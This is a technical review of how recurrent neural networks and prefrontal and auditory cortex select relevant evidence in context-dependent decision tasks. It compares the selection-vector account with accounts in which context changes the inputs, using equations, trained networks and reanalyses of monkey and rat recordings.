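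Non-normal dynamics occur even in simple physical systems. Pagan and colleagues give the example of an overdamped oscillator, such as a weight on a spring with enough friction to stop it swinging. *Non-normal Dynamics on Non-reciprocal Networks* (2025) uses the angle between right eigenvectors as a rough measure of the degree of non-normality, with smaller angles going with stronger transients. In two dimensions, this angle exactly determines the length of the selection vector $s$. Since $s$ is perpendicular to the one decaying eigenvector, an angle $\varphi$ between that eigenvector and the choice axis gives $|s| = 1/\sin\varphi$, which is 1.4 at 45° and 5.8 at 10°.

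### How an added context signal can turn the selection vector

The worked example assumed a different matrix in each context, but a network has only one set of connections. The context cue is a constant input added to the net input of each unit. In a linear network, the cue could not change which input is integrated, because a constant input shifts the fixed points but leaves $M$ unchanged.

In a nonlinear network, the shift changes the gains and so changes $M$. Pagan, Valente and colleagues (2023), in *Brief technical note on linearizing recurrent neural networks*, treat the context as a constant input vector and let the network settle before any evidence arrives. Each context then has its own fixed point and gains.

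Setting $s^{T}M = 0$, with $M$ written in terms of activations, shows what this does to the selection vector:

$$s_k = h'(x_k^*)\sum_j s_j J_{jk}.$$

The entry for unit $k$ is its gain times a weighted sum of its outgoing connections, where each connection counts according to the entry of the unit it reaches. If the cue moves unit $k$ to a completely flat part of its response curve, where the gain is zero, $s_k$ becomes zero, and a push to that unit's activation has no lasting effect. (Whether one describes a change of gain as a change in $s$, in the effective input or in both depends on the choice between activations and firing rates.)

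Gains can even produce the sign reversal in the worked example. Suppose two fast relay units receive $y - z$, and one excites the choice unit while the other inhibits it. With activity measured from the fixed point, $x' = (g_A - g_B)(y - z)$, where $g_A$ is the gain of the excitatory relay and $g_B$ is the gain of the inhibitory one. This gives $x' = y - z$ when a motion cue sets $g_A = 1$ and $g_B = 0$, and $x' = -y + z$ when a colour cue sets $g_A = 0$ and $g_B = 1$.

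*Elucidating the selection mechanisms in context-dependent computation through low-rank neural network modeling* includes a larger network built on a similar principle, with 30,000 units in three equal populations. The first population receives the two stimuli and stores the running total. The second and third relay the stimulus signals to the total, and each context cue drives one of them. The units respond most steeply when their net input is zero, so the cue lowers the average gain of the population it drives from 1 to a value $g$ of about 0.6.

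The weights were chosen so that this modest change is enough. Up to a common scale, stimulus 1 has weight $-g$ through the second population and weight 1 through the third, and for stimulus 2 the weights are swapped. In context 1 the cue drives the second population. The net effect of stimulus 1 is then $-g\cdot g + 1\cdot 1 = 1 - g^2$, or about 0.63, and that of stimulus 2 is $1\cdot g - g\cdot 1 = 0$. In context 2 the results are reversed. The cues don't affect the first population, so the effective inputs stay the same and only the selection vector changes direction. In all 100 networks generated this way, selection worked entirely through the selection vector.

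The stimuli in this network have no overlap with the choice axis at first. After a relevant pulse, the total has reached the fraction

$$1 - e^{-t/\tau} - \frac{t}{\tau}\,e^{-t/\tau}$$

of its final value at time $t$, where $\tau$ is the time constant of a unit. That is 26% after one time constant and 80% after three. As in the worked example, the difference between contexts emerges during relaxation.

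The gain changes also must not disturb the finely tuned feedback that sustains the total. The built network avoids this disturbance because neither cue reaches the population that stores the total. If the same units both store the total and select the input, their connections must keep one eigenvalue near zero in both contexts.

### Where the linear rule fails

A large pulse moves units to other parts of their response curves, which changes the gains, and therefore $M$, while the state is relaxing. The state then leaves the plane perpendicular to $s$, and doubling the pulse may not double the displacement. A strong sustained input can also change the gains for as long as it lasts.

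Even small pulses eventually move the state to a different part of the line, where $M$ and $s$ may differ. For evidence to count equally whatever the running total, the selection vector must point in nearly the same direction all along the line, as Mante and colleagues found in their trained network. The rule also fails at the stable end points of the line. In that network, every eigenvalue there is strongly negative, so a small displacement in any direction decays, and further evidence for the same choice adds nothing.

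Between the ends of the line attractor, the eigenvalue $\lambda_0$ may be only approximately zero. Once the faster transients have decayed, the displacement along the line left by a pulse is $(s\cdot\mathbf{i})\,e^{\lambda_0 t}$. With a unit time constant of 100 milliseconds, the 750 milliseconds of dots last 7.5 time constants. By the end of the dots, an eigenvalue of −0.01 would preserve 93% of the effect of the earliest evidence, and an eigenvalue of −0.1 only 47%.

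Relaxation also takes time, so selection is weakest for the last evidence before the decision. If the network in the worked example commits to a choice half a time constant after a pulse, an irrelevant pulse still contributes 0.61 to the position along the choice axis, compared with 1.39 for a relevant one.

The rule fails more completely in a network without a line attractor. *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models* (2026) simulates a line attractor as its case of perfect integration and compares it with a system in which the decision variable obeys $x' = -0.6x^3 + 2x + 0.1$. This system has stable states near −1.80 and 1.85 and an unstable point between them near −0.05. Pushes of 0.1 and 1 from the unstable point both lead to the stable state near 1.85. A left eigenvector still describes how the state begins to move away, but $s\cdot\mathbf{i}$ no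 longer gives the final displacement.

Selection can work even when integration is imperfect. Mante and colleagues also examined model networks with a saddle point or slow drift between the two choices, and the selection vector was still aligned with the relevant input and orthogonal to the irrelevant one.

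## The view that recurrent dynamics do the selecting

The matrices in the three-dimensional worked example were designed to make it ignore the irrelevant pulse. The case for this mechanism in the brain rests on an RNN that Mante and colleagues trained on a version of the dots task, without designing the mechanism into it. They found that its activity resembled the monkeys' and then worked out how it ignored the irrelevant evidence.

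### Training the network

Every unit could connect to every other unit, and each received motion evidence, colour evidence and two context signals. At each time step, the motion and colour inputs were fresh samples from two normal distributions, whose means represented the strength and direction of the evidence on that trial. The context signals were 0 or 1 and did not change the strength of the sensory inputs, so the colour evidence still arrived at full strength when the network had to judge motion.

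The network gave its answer through a single linear readout, a weighted sum of the responses of all its units. Mante and colleagues started from random connections and trained the network by back-propagation, which calculates how much each connection contributed to the output error and adjusts it accordingly. The target output at the end of the stimulus was +1 if the relevant evidence favoured choice 1 and −1 if it favoured choice 2. Training did not constrain the output earlier in the trial.

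They tested the trained network on 14,400 trials, 200 for each of 72 combinations of motion, colour and context. They had set the noise in the inputs so that the network's accuracy on the relevant evidence roughly matched the monkeys', so the match is a weak test of the model. The irrelevant evidence had no effect on the network's output but weakly affected the monkeys' choices. The output was essentially the running total of the relevant evidence, up to a bound.

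The resemblance in internal activity is better evidence, because the network was not trained on the recordings. Activity in the network moved gradually along a choice axis, motion and colour evidence each pushed it off that axis in proportion to its strength, and the two contexts occupied separate regions of state space. The directions and strengths of the inputs also hardly changed with context, as in the monkeys.

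That last similarity follows largely from the design. In the standard RNN equation, the effective input to the activations is $Bu$, and the context cue changes neither the input weights $B$ nor the evidence $u$. Linearised in its activations, such a network can select only by changing its selection vector. The network therefore shows that recurrent dynamics are sufficient for selection, that ordinary training can find this solution, and that the resulting activity resembles the monkeys'. It doesn't show that a network free to change its inputs would keep them the same across contexts. As Pagan and colleagues argue, the recordings don't rule out context-dependent inputs either.

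### Finding the fixed points

To find out how the network worked, Mante and colleagues looked for its fixed points with the method of Sussillo and Barak. Simulating a network until its activity settles finds only stable fixed points, and simulating it backwards finds only points that are unstable in every direction. Neither approach finds saddles. Sussillo and Barak illustrate this with a two-dimensional system:

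$$x_1' = (1 - x_1^2)\,x_2,\qquad x_2' = \tfrac{1}{2}x_1 - x_2.$$

The system has stable points at $(1, \tfrac12)$ and $(-1, -\tfrac12)$ and a saddle at the origin. Simulated paths that pass near the origin turn away towards one of the stable points. But the function $q = \tfrac12|F|^2$ is zero at all three points, so an algorithm that starts near the origin and moves downhill on $q$ can reach the saddle.

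The gradient of $q$ is $M^{T}F$, with $M$ evaluated at the current state. This can be zero even where the state is still moving, so the search sometimes stops at a point that isn't a fixed point. Such a point is still useful if the motion there is slow enough that, for some displacements $\delta x$ from it, the linear term $M\,\delta x$ is larger than both the leftover velocity and the second-order terms. This can hold in a ring-shaped region around the point, because the leftover velocity dominates very close to it and the second-order terms dominate far away.

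The search for fixed points starts many times from states the network visits during its task, since fixed points elsewhere may be irrelevant to the computation. Any constant input has to stay on during the search. Sussillo and Barak trained a 200-unit network to produce sine waves at 51 frequencies, with a constant input specifying the frequency, and each value of that input had its own fixed point. The dots network therefore needs a separate search for each context cue.

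This search found two rows of fixed points, both running along the choice axis but separated along the context axis. One row existed only under the motion cue and the other only under the colour cue. At each point between the ends of a row, the right eigenvector with eigenvalue near zero pointed towards the neighbouring points, so each row approximated a line attractor. While evidence arrived, the state moved parallel to the line at a distance proportional to the average strength of the evidence. When the evidence stopped, the state relaxed back to the line.

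### Pulses from points on the line

Mante and colleagues then placed the network at one of these fixed points, gave it a one-millisecond pulse of motion or colour evidence, and let it relax. They repeated this from the other fixed points and in both contexts.

Motion and colour pulses both immediately moved the state a substantial distance along the line, whether or not they were relevant. A motion pulse moved it about equally far in the two contexts. Relaxation then carried the state further in the same direction in the motion context, but undid the movement in the colour context. For colour pulses, the effects of the two contexts were reversed. The linear approximation around each fixed point reproduced these paths well, so the rule $s\cdot\mathbf{i}$ accounts for the full nonlinear network's response to a brief input.

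At every fixed point along the line, the selection vector was strongly aligned with the relevant input and orthogonal to the irrelevant one. The linear theory doesn't guarantee this consistency, so training must have produced it.

The network also made it possible to check the analysis of the monkeys' recordings, because its input directions and line attractors were known. The regression vector for choice closely matched the line attractor in both contexts. The regression vector for motion matched the network's motion input weights when motion was irrelevant, but leaned strongly towards the choice axis when motion was relevant, because the accumulated motion evidence moved the state along that axis. Subtracting the choice component corrects for this, but in the network it also removed a real overlap between the motion input and the choice axis. The same correction could have removed such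 an overlap from the monkeys' plots.

This account is appealing partly because it needs no filter outside the integrating circuit, and Mante and colleagues say that it extends easily to many inputs. Counting equations makes this plausible. With $k$ streams of evidence, the selection vector in a given context has to satisfy $s\cdot\rho = 1$, have a chosen dot product with the relevant input, and have a dot product of zero with each of the other $k-1$ inputs. These are $k+1$ linear equations with one unknown per unit, and they have a solution whenever the choice axis and the inputs are linearly independent. For ten streams and a hundred units, there are 11 equations in 100 unknowns. The counting argument doesn't show that one set of connections can produce all $k$ selection vectors as the cue changes, which is the harder requirement.

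### Networks with drift or a saddle

The monkeys' activity differed from the network's in some ways that looked like imperfect integration, such as drift towards one target. Mante and colleagues trained two variants of the network to see whether the selection mechanism depended on a good line attractor.

The first network had an urgency signal, which an extra input turned on. It was trained to reproduce the running total of one of two competing accumulators throughout the stimulus, rather than just give the right answer at the end. Each accumulator drifts towards its own bound regardless of the evidence. After training, each context had a single stable fixed point, at the bound, and a curve of slow points leading to it. The state drifted along this curve even without evidence, so the curve was not an approximate line attractor. The paths for the two choices were asymmetric, as they were in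 the monkeys.

For the second variant, they used only strong evidence and removed the network's internal noise. A network can answer correctly under these conditions without integrating for long, and this one didn't learn long integration. It had a saddle point between the two choices, with slow points only near the saddle, and the state soon moved toward one choice. Trials with the same choice all ended at the same position along the choice axis, regardless of the strength of the evidence.

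The selection vector still worked in both variants, so objections to the line attractor don't automatically count against the selection vector. But both variants had the same ungated architecture as the original. They add evidence that recurrent selection can work without good integration, but they don't test whether the inputs might do the selecting.

### Where the network and the cortex differ

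Urgency and instability don't explain one remaining difference between the monkeys and the network. In the monkeys, the arcs along the motion and colour axes had almost disappeared by the time the dots did, whereas in the network they lasted as long as the evidence, as the linear theory predicts for a steady input.

Mante and colleagues suggest that the brain weakens the sensory inputs to prefrontal cortex once the monkey has reached a decision. This suggestion fits the early decisions that Aoi and colleagues inferred from the same recordings. It fits less well with their finding that motion and colour information persisted in other directions after the original arcs had faded. If the suggestion is right, the inputs change as the decision progresses rather than with the context, a change that the original network cannot make.

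The 2013 paper presents recurrent dynamics as sufficient to select the motion evidence in both monkeys and the colour evidence in monkey A, but allows that the brain may have several selection mechanisms.

### Running the linear approximation through a whole trial

A one-millisecond pulse is an easy test of a linear approximation because the state stays close to the fixed point. Over a whole trial, the state passes many fixed points, and the analysis doesn't specify which one to linearise around at each moment. *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) makes the related objection that a linear approximation around a hyperbolic fixed point, one with no eigenvalue whose real part is zero, can't be valid across a region that contains several isolated fixed points. The theorem that usually justifies linearising also doesn't cover points on the line attractor, because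 it applies only to hyperbolic fixed points and a line attractor has an eigenvalue of zero by definition.

Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021), in *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems*, addressed the practical side of this by training a linear model alongside the RNN. At each time step, a small auxiliary network takes the linear model's previous state $a_{t-1}$ and proposes a nearby point $e_t$ to linearise around. The model then updates its state by

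$$a_t = e_t + M(e_t)\,(a_{t-1} - e_t) + \mathbf{i}_t,$$

where $M(e_t)$ and the effective input $\mathbf{i}_t$ come from the RNN's own weights. Training penalises four things: errors by the RNN on the task, errors by the linear model on the task, differences between their states, and proposed points that are not close to fixed points of the RNN. If training succeeds, the linear model can run through a whole trial by itself, switching from one linearisation to the next.

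They applied this to a 128-unit RNN that had to output the running total of whichever of two noisy inputs the context selected. Their linear model tracked the RNN closely on new trials. An ordinary linearisation drifted so far from the RNN's path over many steps that the researchers could use it only to predict one step ahead, and even then it was less accurate than their model was over entire trials.

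The solution had the same form as the 2013 solution. In each context, one mode had an eigenvalue of 1, meaning that it persists in discrete time, while the others decayed quickly. Each context had its own line of points, and the selection vectors projected strongly onto the relevant input axis and were approximately orthogonal to the irrelevant one.

The added penalties could have pushed the RNN towards a solution that is easy to linearise. This did happen on the three-switch memory task, where training with the linear model replaced the usual saddles with marginally stable points. For context-dependent integration, however, Smith and colleagues also trained an RNN without the linear model, and it reached basically the same solution. Their result therefore strengthens the claim that local linear dynamics describe what these networks do over a full trial, not only after a brief pulse.

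Context can also arrive in the same stream as the evidence. In the phrase "not bad", "not" changes how "bad" contributes to a judgement of sentiment. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020), in *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, extended the reverse engineering of sentiment networks to such cases. They identified the words that change the effect of other words, and measured the strength and duration of those changes. They then added similar effects to a bag-of-words model, which normally scores a text by adding up a fixed value for each word. The additions recovered more than 90% of the RNN's advantage over the plain model, which is good evidence that they had found the contextual effects that matter for performance. The result doesn't show whether "not" acts on the selection vector or on the effective input of "bad", because a model that only adjusts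 word scores has neither.

### How far separately trained networks agree

A single trained network might have found an unusual solution. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* tests for this by training many networks. It covers the plain RNN and three gated architectures, whose units have learned switches that control how much of the old state to keep. Combining these four architectures with two nonlinearities, three network sizes and four strengths of a penalty on large weights gave 96 configurations. The researchers trained each with 30 random seeds, for a total of 2,880 networks per task.

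In networks trained on context-dependent integration, the shapes of the activity patterns varied systematically with architecture and nonlinearity. By one standard measure, some trained networks were more similar to untrained networks than to trained networks with a different nonlinearity. The fixed points were more alike, forming approximate line attractors in every architecture and with both nonlinearities, although their detailed arrangement varied with the nonlinearity.

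The plain RNNs integrated relevant evidence through a single mode with an eigenvalue of 1, and the evidence entered along the corresponding left eigenvector, as in 2013. The gated networks had many eigenvalues near 1. To count the modes that mattered, the researchers removed them one at a time, starting with the smallest eigenvalues, and recalculated the response to one unit of relevant input. One mode was enough to produce the response in the plain RNNs, but the response in the gated networks depended on many. A single selection vector therefore only partly describes integration in a gated network.

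This analysis covered only one context and only the relevant input. It supports the claim that trained networks converge on integration along a line, with left eigenvectors determining how much an input counts. It does not show whether the networks all reject the irrelevant input in the same way.

Qian and Pehlevan (2025), a separate group, found even closer agreement among plain RNNs in *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks*. They trained ten networks at each of four scales of initial connection strength. All of the networks learned the solution with two line attractors, and a linear transformation of any network's activity almost perfectly predicted another's. Qian and Pehlevan also cite Pagan and colleagues, whose large population of trained RNNs occupied only one corner of the range of solutions compatible with neural data. However,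 where a network falls in that range depends on the coordinates used for linearising.

Networks trained on the same task don't always converge on the same solution. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) reports varied solutions for each task it examines, and some differences appear only when the networks have to extrapolate beyond their training. In *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026), networks with the same task and training objective also developed different internal structures. The convergence on two line attractors is therefore a real finding about context-dependent integration, or at least about how networks learn it under standard training.

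Qian and Pehlevan tried to separate the effects of the task from those of the training. They trained a new network on the same task and penalized it whenever its activity could linearly predict that of a standard network. The penalty ignored the activity that drives the output, which has to be similar if both networks answer correctly. The new network integrated the relevant input with oscillating activity instead of a line attractor. It had unstable fixed points but didn't use them, at least directly, to store the total. So the task doesn't require a line attractor, and the agreement among standard networks partly reflects what gradient descent tends to find.

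A simpler problem suggests a possible reason for that tendency. Qian and Pehlevan (2026), in *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks*, analysed linear networks that have to reproduce a brief input after a delay. For all but short delays, the best way to keep the connection weights small is to use a single persistent direction, much like a line attractor, and gradient descent from small initial weights finds such a solution. The best way to keep activity low is to pass the signal through a chain of activity patterns that amplifies it just in time for the readout, though this makes the network more sensitive to noise. Brains may well be under pressure to limit activity, which standard training doesn't impose. The small-weight solution is symmetric, so its selection vector is parallel to its line attractor. A preference for small weights might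 therefore explain why trained networks have line attractors, but it doesn't by itself explain the non-normal dynamics that let them select inputs.

For the dots task, the monkeys' recordings look more like activity in the standard networks than in the oscillating alternative. In the oscillating network, the contexts differed in the shape of their paths rather than in the region of state space those paths occupied, and linear estimates of the irrelevant evidence were often wrong. In monkey A, the two contexts occupied separate regions, and irrelevant motion and colour were both clearly visible along stable axes.

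## The view that the inputs are changed instead

Context can change an input by blocking irrelevant evidence before it reaches the integrator (early gating) or by changing the input's direction, which can happen inside the integrating circuit. Early gating is the simplest such change, but monkey A's recordings fit it badly. The view that context changes the inputs is harder to reject than early gating because it also allows for changes in direction.

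The two-unit network with the selection vector $(1, 1)$ shows how this could work. The network stays the same in both contexts, but a motion pulse pushes it by $(1, 1)$ when motion matters and by $(1, -1)$ when colour matters. The two pulses have the same magnitude, and both initially move the state one unit along the choice axis. The state then settles at 2 after the relevant pulse and at 0 after the irrelevant one. The time courses, $2 - e^{-t}$ and $e^{-t}$, are the same as in the three-dimensional example, where only the selection vector changed. This is indirect input modulation, because the part of the input that changes is orthogonal to the choice axis, whereas direct input modulation changes the part parallel to the axis.

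Langdon and Engel (2025), in *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks*, note that most hand-built circuit models of context-dependent decisions inhibit currently irrelevant sensory representations. Barbosa, Proville and colleagues (2023), in *Early selection of task-relevant features through population gating*, trace a similar proposal to early neural network models, in which signals from prefrontal cortex push irrelevant sensory units onto the flat part of their response curves.

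### One feedback loop and two populations

The clearest networks of this kind have a connection matrix of rank one, meaning that it contains only one independent direction:

$$J_{jk} = \frac{1}{N}\,m_j\,n_k.$$

The feedback takes a single weighted sum of the firing rates, with weights $n$, and returns it to the units in the pattern $m$. As Valente, Pillow and Ostojic, in *Extracting computational mechanisms from neural data using low-rank RNNs*, explain, the activations then have a simple form. Leaving out the constant context cue, they are

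$$x(t) = \kappa(t)\,m + v_A(t)\,I^A + v_B(t)\,I^B.$$

Here $I^A$ and $I^B$ are the patterns in which the two streams of evidence enter, $v_A$ and $v_B$ are smoothed versions of those streams, and $\kappa$ is the running total. Linearising as before, with $g_k$ for the gain of unit $k$ and $\kappa$ measured from a fixed point, gives

$$\frac{d\kappa}{dt} = (f - 1)\,\kappa + w_A v_A + w_B v_B,$$

$$f = \frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k g_k m_k,\qquad w_A = \frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k g_k I^A_k,$$

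and likewise for $w_B$. The network integrates when $f = 1$, and it ignores stream B when $w_B = 0$.

If a context cue scaled every gain by the same factor, $w_A$, $w_B$ and $f$ would all shrink together and the network would not select either input. Two populations with separate gains can avoid this. Suppose that, at full gain, a motion population contributes 1 to the weight on motion and −0.1 to the weight on colour, and that a colour population does the opposite. The motion cue leaves the first population at a gain of 1 and lowers the second to 0.1. The weight on motion is then $1 - 0.01 = 0.99$, and the weight on colour is $0.1 - 0.1 = 0$. The colour cue swaps the two gains, and therefore the two weights. If each population contributes 0.91 to $f$ at full gain, $f$ is about 1 in both contexts, so the network keeps its line attractor.

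The terms $v_A I^A$ and $v_B I^B$ don't depend on context, so irrelevant evidence moves the activations as far as relevant evidence does, and only its contribution to the total changes. The large arcs that irrelevant evidence produced in monkey A therefore don't rule out this kind of gating. In terms of firing rates, a rank-one network cannot change its selection vector, so selection comes entirely from the change in its inputs, although in terms of activations the same network appears to change its selection vector and not its inputs.

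Dubreuil, Valente and colleagues developed this account in 2022. *Linking task structure and neural network dynamics*, a commentary by Márton, Zhou and Rajan, describes how Dubreuil and colleagues tested whether the populations are necessary. They trained networks on five tasks and found distinct populations in only two: context-dependent decisions, and judging whether two stimuli separated by a delay match. They then replaced the learned weights with random draws from the Gaussian distribution that best fitted them, which erases any division into populations. The redrawn networks did worse on those two tasks but not on the other three. Márton and colleagues conclude that a network needs separate populations when the same input must have different effects at different times.

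The test shows that networks of this type need some division of labour, but it does not establish how many populations there are. Dubreuil, Valente and colleagues also found a solution with three populations that took part in the task and a fourth that did not.

### How closely rank-one networks mimic others

A rank-one network is a severe simplification, so it matters whether its activity resembles that of unrestricted networks. Valente and colleagues trained full-rank networks on the task and fitted rank-one networks to their firing rates, unit by unit. The fitted networks reproduced the activity accurately, and higher ranks improved the fit only slightly. The fitted networks also performed the task when connected to the original readout, although the fitting had not used the original network's answers. Truncating the trained connection matrix to its strongest directions worked much less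 well and required a rank of 4 or 5 to reach comparable accuracy.

Clustering the fitted weights divided the units into three groups, two of which received strong context cues. Silencing either of these two groups impaired the rank-one network in one context but not the other. Each unit in the fitted network corresponds to one in the original, so Valente and colleagues could silence the same units there, and performance fell in the same context. The fit therefore revealed groups of units that the full-rank network depends on in each context, even though these groups weren't apparent in its own weights.

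It's less clear that the silencing experiment favours a change in the inputs. *Elucidating the selection mechanisms in context-dependent computation through low-rank neural network modeling* describes a 30,000-unit network built to select entirely through its selection vector. Its weights imply that silencing the third population would leave the relevant stimulus with a weight of −0.36 in context 1 and the irrelevant one with a weight of 0.6, so the network would often answer wrongly. In context 2, the relevant stimulus would still have the larger weight, 1 against −0.6, so silencing would mostly damage one context in this network too.

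Valente and colleagues also fitted rank-one networks to the 2013 recordings, using 727 units from monkey A and 574 from monkey F. They first denoised the averages as in 2013 and subtracted the activity common to all conditions. On eight held-out conditions, the networks explained 66% of the variance in monkey A and 57% in monkey F, and higher ranks again added little. The fitted networks could do the task with a linear readout. Most of the units, 570 in monkey A and 389 in monkey F, had small weights, and silencing them hardly affected performance, which suggests that a minority of the recorded units supports the computation.

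These fits show that a circuit that selects through its inputs could produce much of the recorded activity, but they can't show that the monkeys' brains work this way, because the rank-one restriction excludes the alternative in advance. The comparison with artificial networks has the same problem. Pagan and colleagues found that full-rank networks trained on the task mostly change their selection vector, even when described in firing rates. A rank-one network can therefore closely match the activity of a network that selects differently.

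### A circuit of eight labelled nodes

The latent circuit model of Langdon and Engel doesn't require the network under study to have a low rank. It describes the firing rates $y$ of many units as a mixture of the activity $x$ of a few nodes:

$$y = Qx,\qquad \frac{dx}{dt} = -x + [\,w_{\text{rec}}\,x + w_{\text{in}}\,u\,]_+.$$

The bracket replaces negative values with zero. The columns of $Q$ are perpendicular patterns of activity across the population, one for each node. The circuit for the dots task has eight nodes, two each for context, direction of motion, colour and choice. The fitting procedure adjusts $Q$ and the connections between nodes until the small circuit reproduces the activity of the large network and performs the task.

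Langdon and Engel first fitted the model to an RNN with 40 excitatory and 10 inhibitory units, and it explained 96% of the variance in held-out trials. Each sensory node excited the corresponding choice node. The motion-context node inhibited both colour nodes, and the colour-context node inhibited both motion nodes. Evidence that reaches a strongly inhibited node produces little or no activity there, so little reaches the choice nodes. Pagan and colleagues classify the idealised version of this circuit as entirely indirect input modulation, because context acts on the nodes that feed the choice nodes and never on a direct input to the choice nodes.

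A good fit could still misrepresent how the RNN works, so Langdon and Engel checked the circuit against the RNN's connections, $W$, which the fitting had not used. If the model is right, $Q^{T}WQ$ should approximately equal $w_{\text{rec}}$. The correlation between the two was 0.89.

They then altered the connections. Changing the connection from node $j$ to node $i$ in the small circuit corresponds to adding a multiple of $q_i q_j^{T}$ to $W$, where $q_i$ and $q_j$ are the matching columns of $Q$, which changes many of the RNN's connections in a coordinated way. Weakening the inhibition from the motion-context node to the colour nodes should make colour influence choices in the motion context, and weakening the excitation from the red node to the right-choice node should make rightward choices rarer in the colour context. Both effects occurred in the RNN. These interventions are much stronger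 evidence about the RNN than the fit alone.

The result was also common across networks. Langdon and Engel trained 200 RNNs from random starting points and fitted 100 latent circuits to each, keeping the ten best. The solutions formed three clusters. Circuits in the largest cluster were symmetric, while those in the other two inhibited some sensory nodes more strongly and compensated with stronger self-excitation. Context nodes inhibited irrelevant sensory nodes in all three clusters.

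One reason for caution is that the training penalised high firing rates, and suppressing an irrelevant signal is an easy way to keep rates low. Pagan and colleagues also object to the design of the small circuit, which allows each input to enter only its own node and each output to come only from its own node. The fitting can change the strengths of these links but not their arrangement, and it's unclear whether a circuit without these restrictions would give the same result.

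Langdon and Engel have a partial reply. They found the same inhibition after relaxing the requirement that the input patterns be orthogonal, and in RNNs with other nonlinearities. They also fitted circuits to activity that they had shuffled between conditions. Those circuits still performed the task, but their connections varied more, so the activity constrains the fitted connections more than the task alone does. The connection changes also worked in the RNN itself, so the inhibition is unlikely to be purely an artefact of the labels. But none of these tests compares the labelled circuit with an equally small unlabelled one.

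When Langdon and Engel analysed the dynamics of their RNNs, they found the same selection vector mechanism as in 2013. They conclude that it is a local linear description of the inhibitory circuit, and they don't regard their finding as a refutation of it. If they are right, part of the dispute is about the level of description. The rest is an empirical disagreement about whether signals that drive the monkeys' choices are suppressed in prefrontal cortex when they are irrelevant.

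### Suppressed signals in the monkeys' recordings

Flesch, Saxe and Summerfield reported such suppression in 2022. They scanned the brains of people judging one of two features of pictures of trees, with a cue on each trial indicating which feature mattered. Activity patterns varied less with the irrelevant feature than with the relevant one, an effect they called compression. The same geometry emerged in feedforward networks that started training with small weights. They then applied the same analysis to the 2013 monkey recordings, measuring how much the population's activity differed between every pair of conditions and comparing the results with the predictions of several coding schemes. They found what looked like compression there too.

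A year later, Flesch and colleagues published a joint note with three of the researchers behind the 2013 paper. In it, they attributed the disagreement to two differences in method. The reanalysis coded colour as red versus green, while the original analysis coded it as evidence for a side. The reanalysis also didn't separate the sensory signals from the dominant signal for the upcoming eye movement.

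The second difference can create apparent compression. Suppose, for illustration, that leftward and rightward motion produce patterns 1 unit apart in both contexts, and the two eye movements produce patterns 4 units apart in a perpendicular direction. In the motion context, leftward motion goes with leftward eye movements, so the two motion conditions differ by $\sqrt{1^2 + 4^2}$, or about 4.1. In the colour context, the coloured targets swap sides at random, so each motion condition contains equal numbers of leftward and rightward eye movements. The eye-movement signal averages out, leaving a difference of 1. The motion signal therefore appears about four times smaller when motion is irrelevant, although it hasn't changed.

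The joint note reports that data simulated from the 2013 mechanism, with uncompressed inputs, reproduced the results of the reanalysis. Both groups now accept that the monkey recordings are consistent with largely uncompressed inputs. The human result stands, because that experiment balanced the judgements against the responses people used to report them. The note leaves open why the two datasets differ, but suggests the recording method, stimuli, species or brain area as possible reasons.

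The correction doesn't explain away the suppression that Langdon and Engel later found in the same recordings. They coded colour by the side it favoured, as the 2013 paper did, and they report that correlations with choice don't explain their result. They fitted the latent circuit to averages from 483 units in monkey A and 323 in monkey F. In both monkeys, the motion and colour signals were significantly weaker along the fitted motion and colour axes when they were irrelevant. When they fixed the connections between nodes at zero, the fit produced different axes and the suppression mostly disappeared.

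So irrelevant evidence is suppressed along some directions in the recordings but not along others. Langdon and Engel argue that the suppressed directions are the ones that matter for behaviour, partly because of a test on an RNN. They trained a linear decoder to read the motion evidence from the RNN's activity, and irrelevant motion appeared at full strength along the decoder's axis. Pushing the activity along the latent circuit's motion axis shifted the RNN's choices, but an equal push along the decoder's axis hardly affected them, so a direction can carry information that the network doesn't use.

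The test is a good reason to be cautious about directions found through correlation, but it applies less directly to the 2013 axes because Mante and colleagues used regression vectors rather than a decoder's weights. A decoder's weights are chosen together to best predict the evidence, which can mean subtracting signals that the units share, whereas each regression coefficient describes a single unit.

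In the monkeys, only error trials could be used to test whether suppression affects behaviour. If errors happen when suppression fails, irrelevant signals should be stronger on those trials. Langdon and Engel found this pattern in both contexts and both animals, using trials on which motion and colour favoured opposite targets. But a monkey that errs on such a trial has chosen the target that the irrelevant evidence favoured, so any choice signal left on the motion or colour axis would make that evidence look stronger on error trials and weaker on correct ones. Their check on correlations with choice reduces this concern, but an experiment that pushed activity along the two kinds of axis would be far more convincing.

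The eight-dimensional space defined by the model's axes also accounted for only 11% of the total variance in the recorded activity in monkey A and 7% in monkey F. These shares are larger than those captured by the version without connections (about 1% in each animal) and comparable with other estimates of task-related activity in this region. Within that space the circuit fitted well, explaining 88% and 76% of the variance on held-out data. The suppression is real along these axes, but this doesn't show that the evidence reaches the choice through them.

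### Selection in sensory cortex

If context changes the inputs before they reach frontal cortex, sensory areas should show some sign of it. Barbosa and colleagues looked for such a sign in recordings from rats. The rats heard a 250-millisecond sound that combined a high or low warble with a burst of noise from the left or right. The relevant feature was pitch in one context and location in the other. The rats had to lick a port for one value of that feature and withhold a response for the other.

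Primary auditory cortex, the first cortical area in the hearing pathway, carried both features in both contexts. Barbosa and colleagues found that decoders trained on trials in which a feature was irrelevant worked equally well when it was relevant, but decoders trained on relevant trials did much worse on irrelevant ones. This is because a feature always moved activity along one axis, and the stimulus calling for a lick also moved it along a second axis, but only when that feature was relevant. Context therefore changed the direction of the signal.

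To find a possible mechanism, Barbosa and colleagues trained a rank-one RNN on a similar task. It had two populations, each of which passed on its preferred stimulus in one context and had a low gain in the other. The context cue lowered a population's gain by driving its units harder, so each population should fire less before the sound in the context where it passes on its stimulus. The researchers used this prediction to sort 130 neurons from auditory cortex. Before the sound, 48 fired less in the location context and 36 fired less in the pitch context. After the sound, each group signalled the relevant response in the context where it had fired less, and hardly at all in the other. Randomly chosen groups of neurons were less selective.

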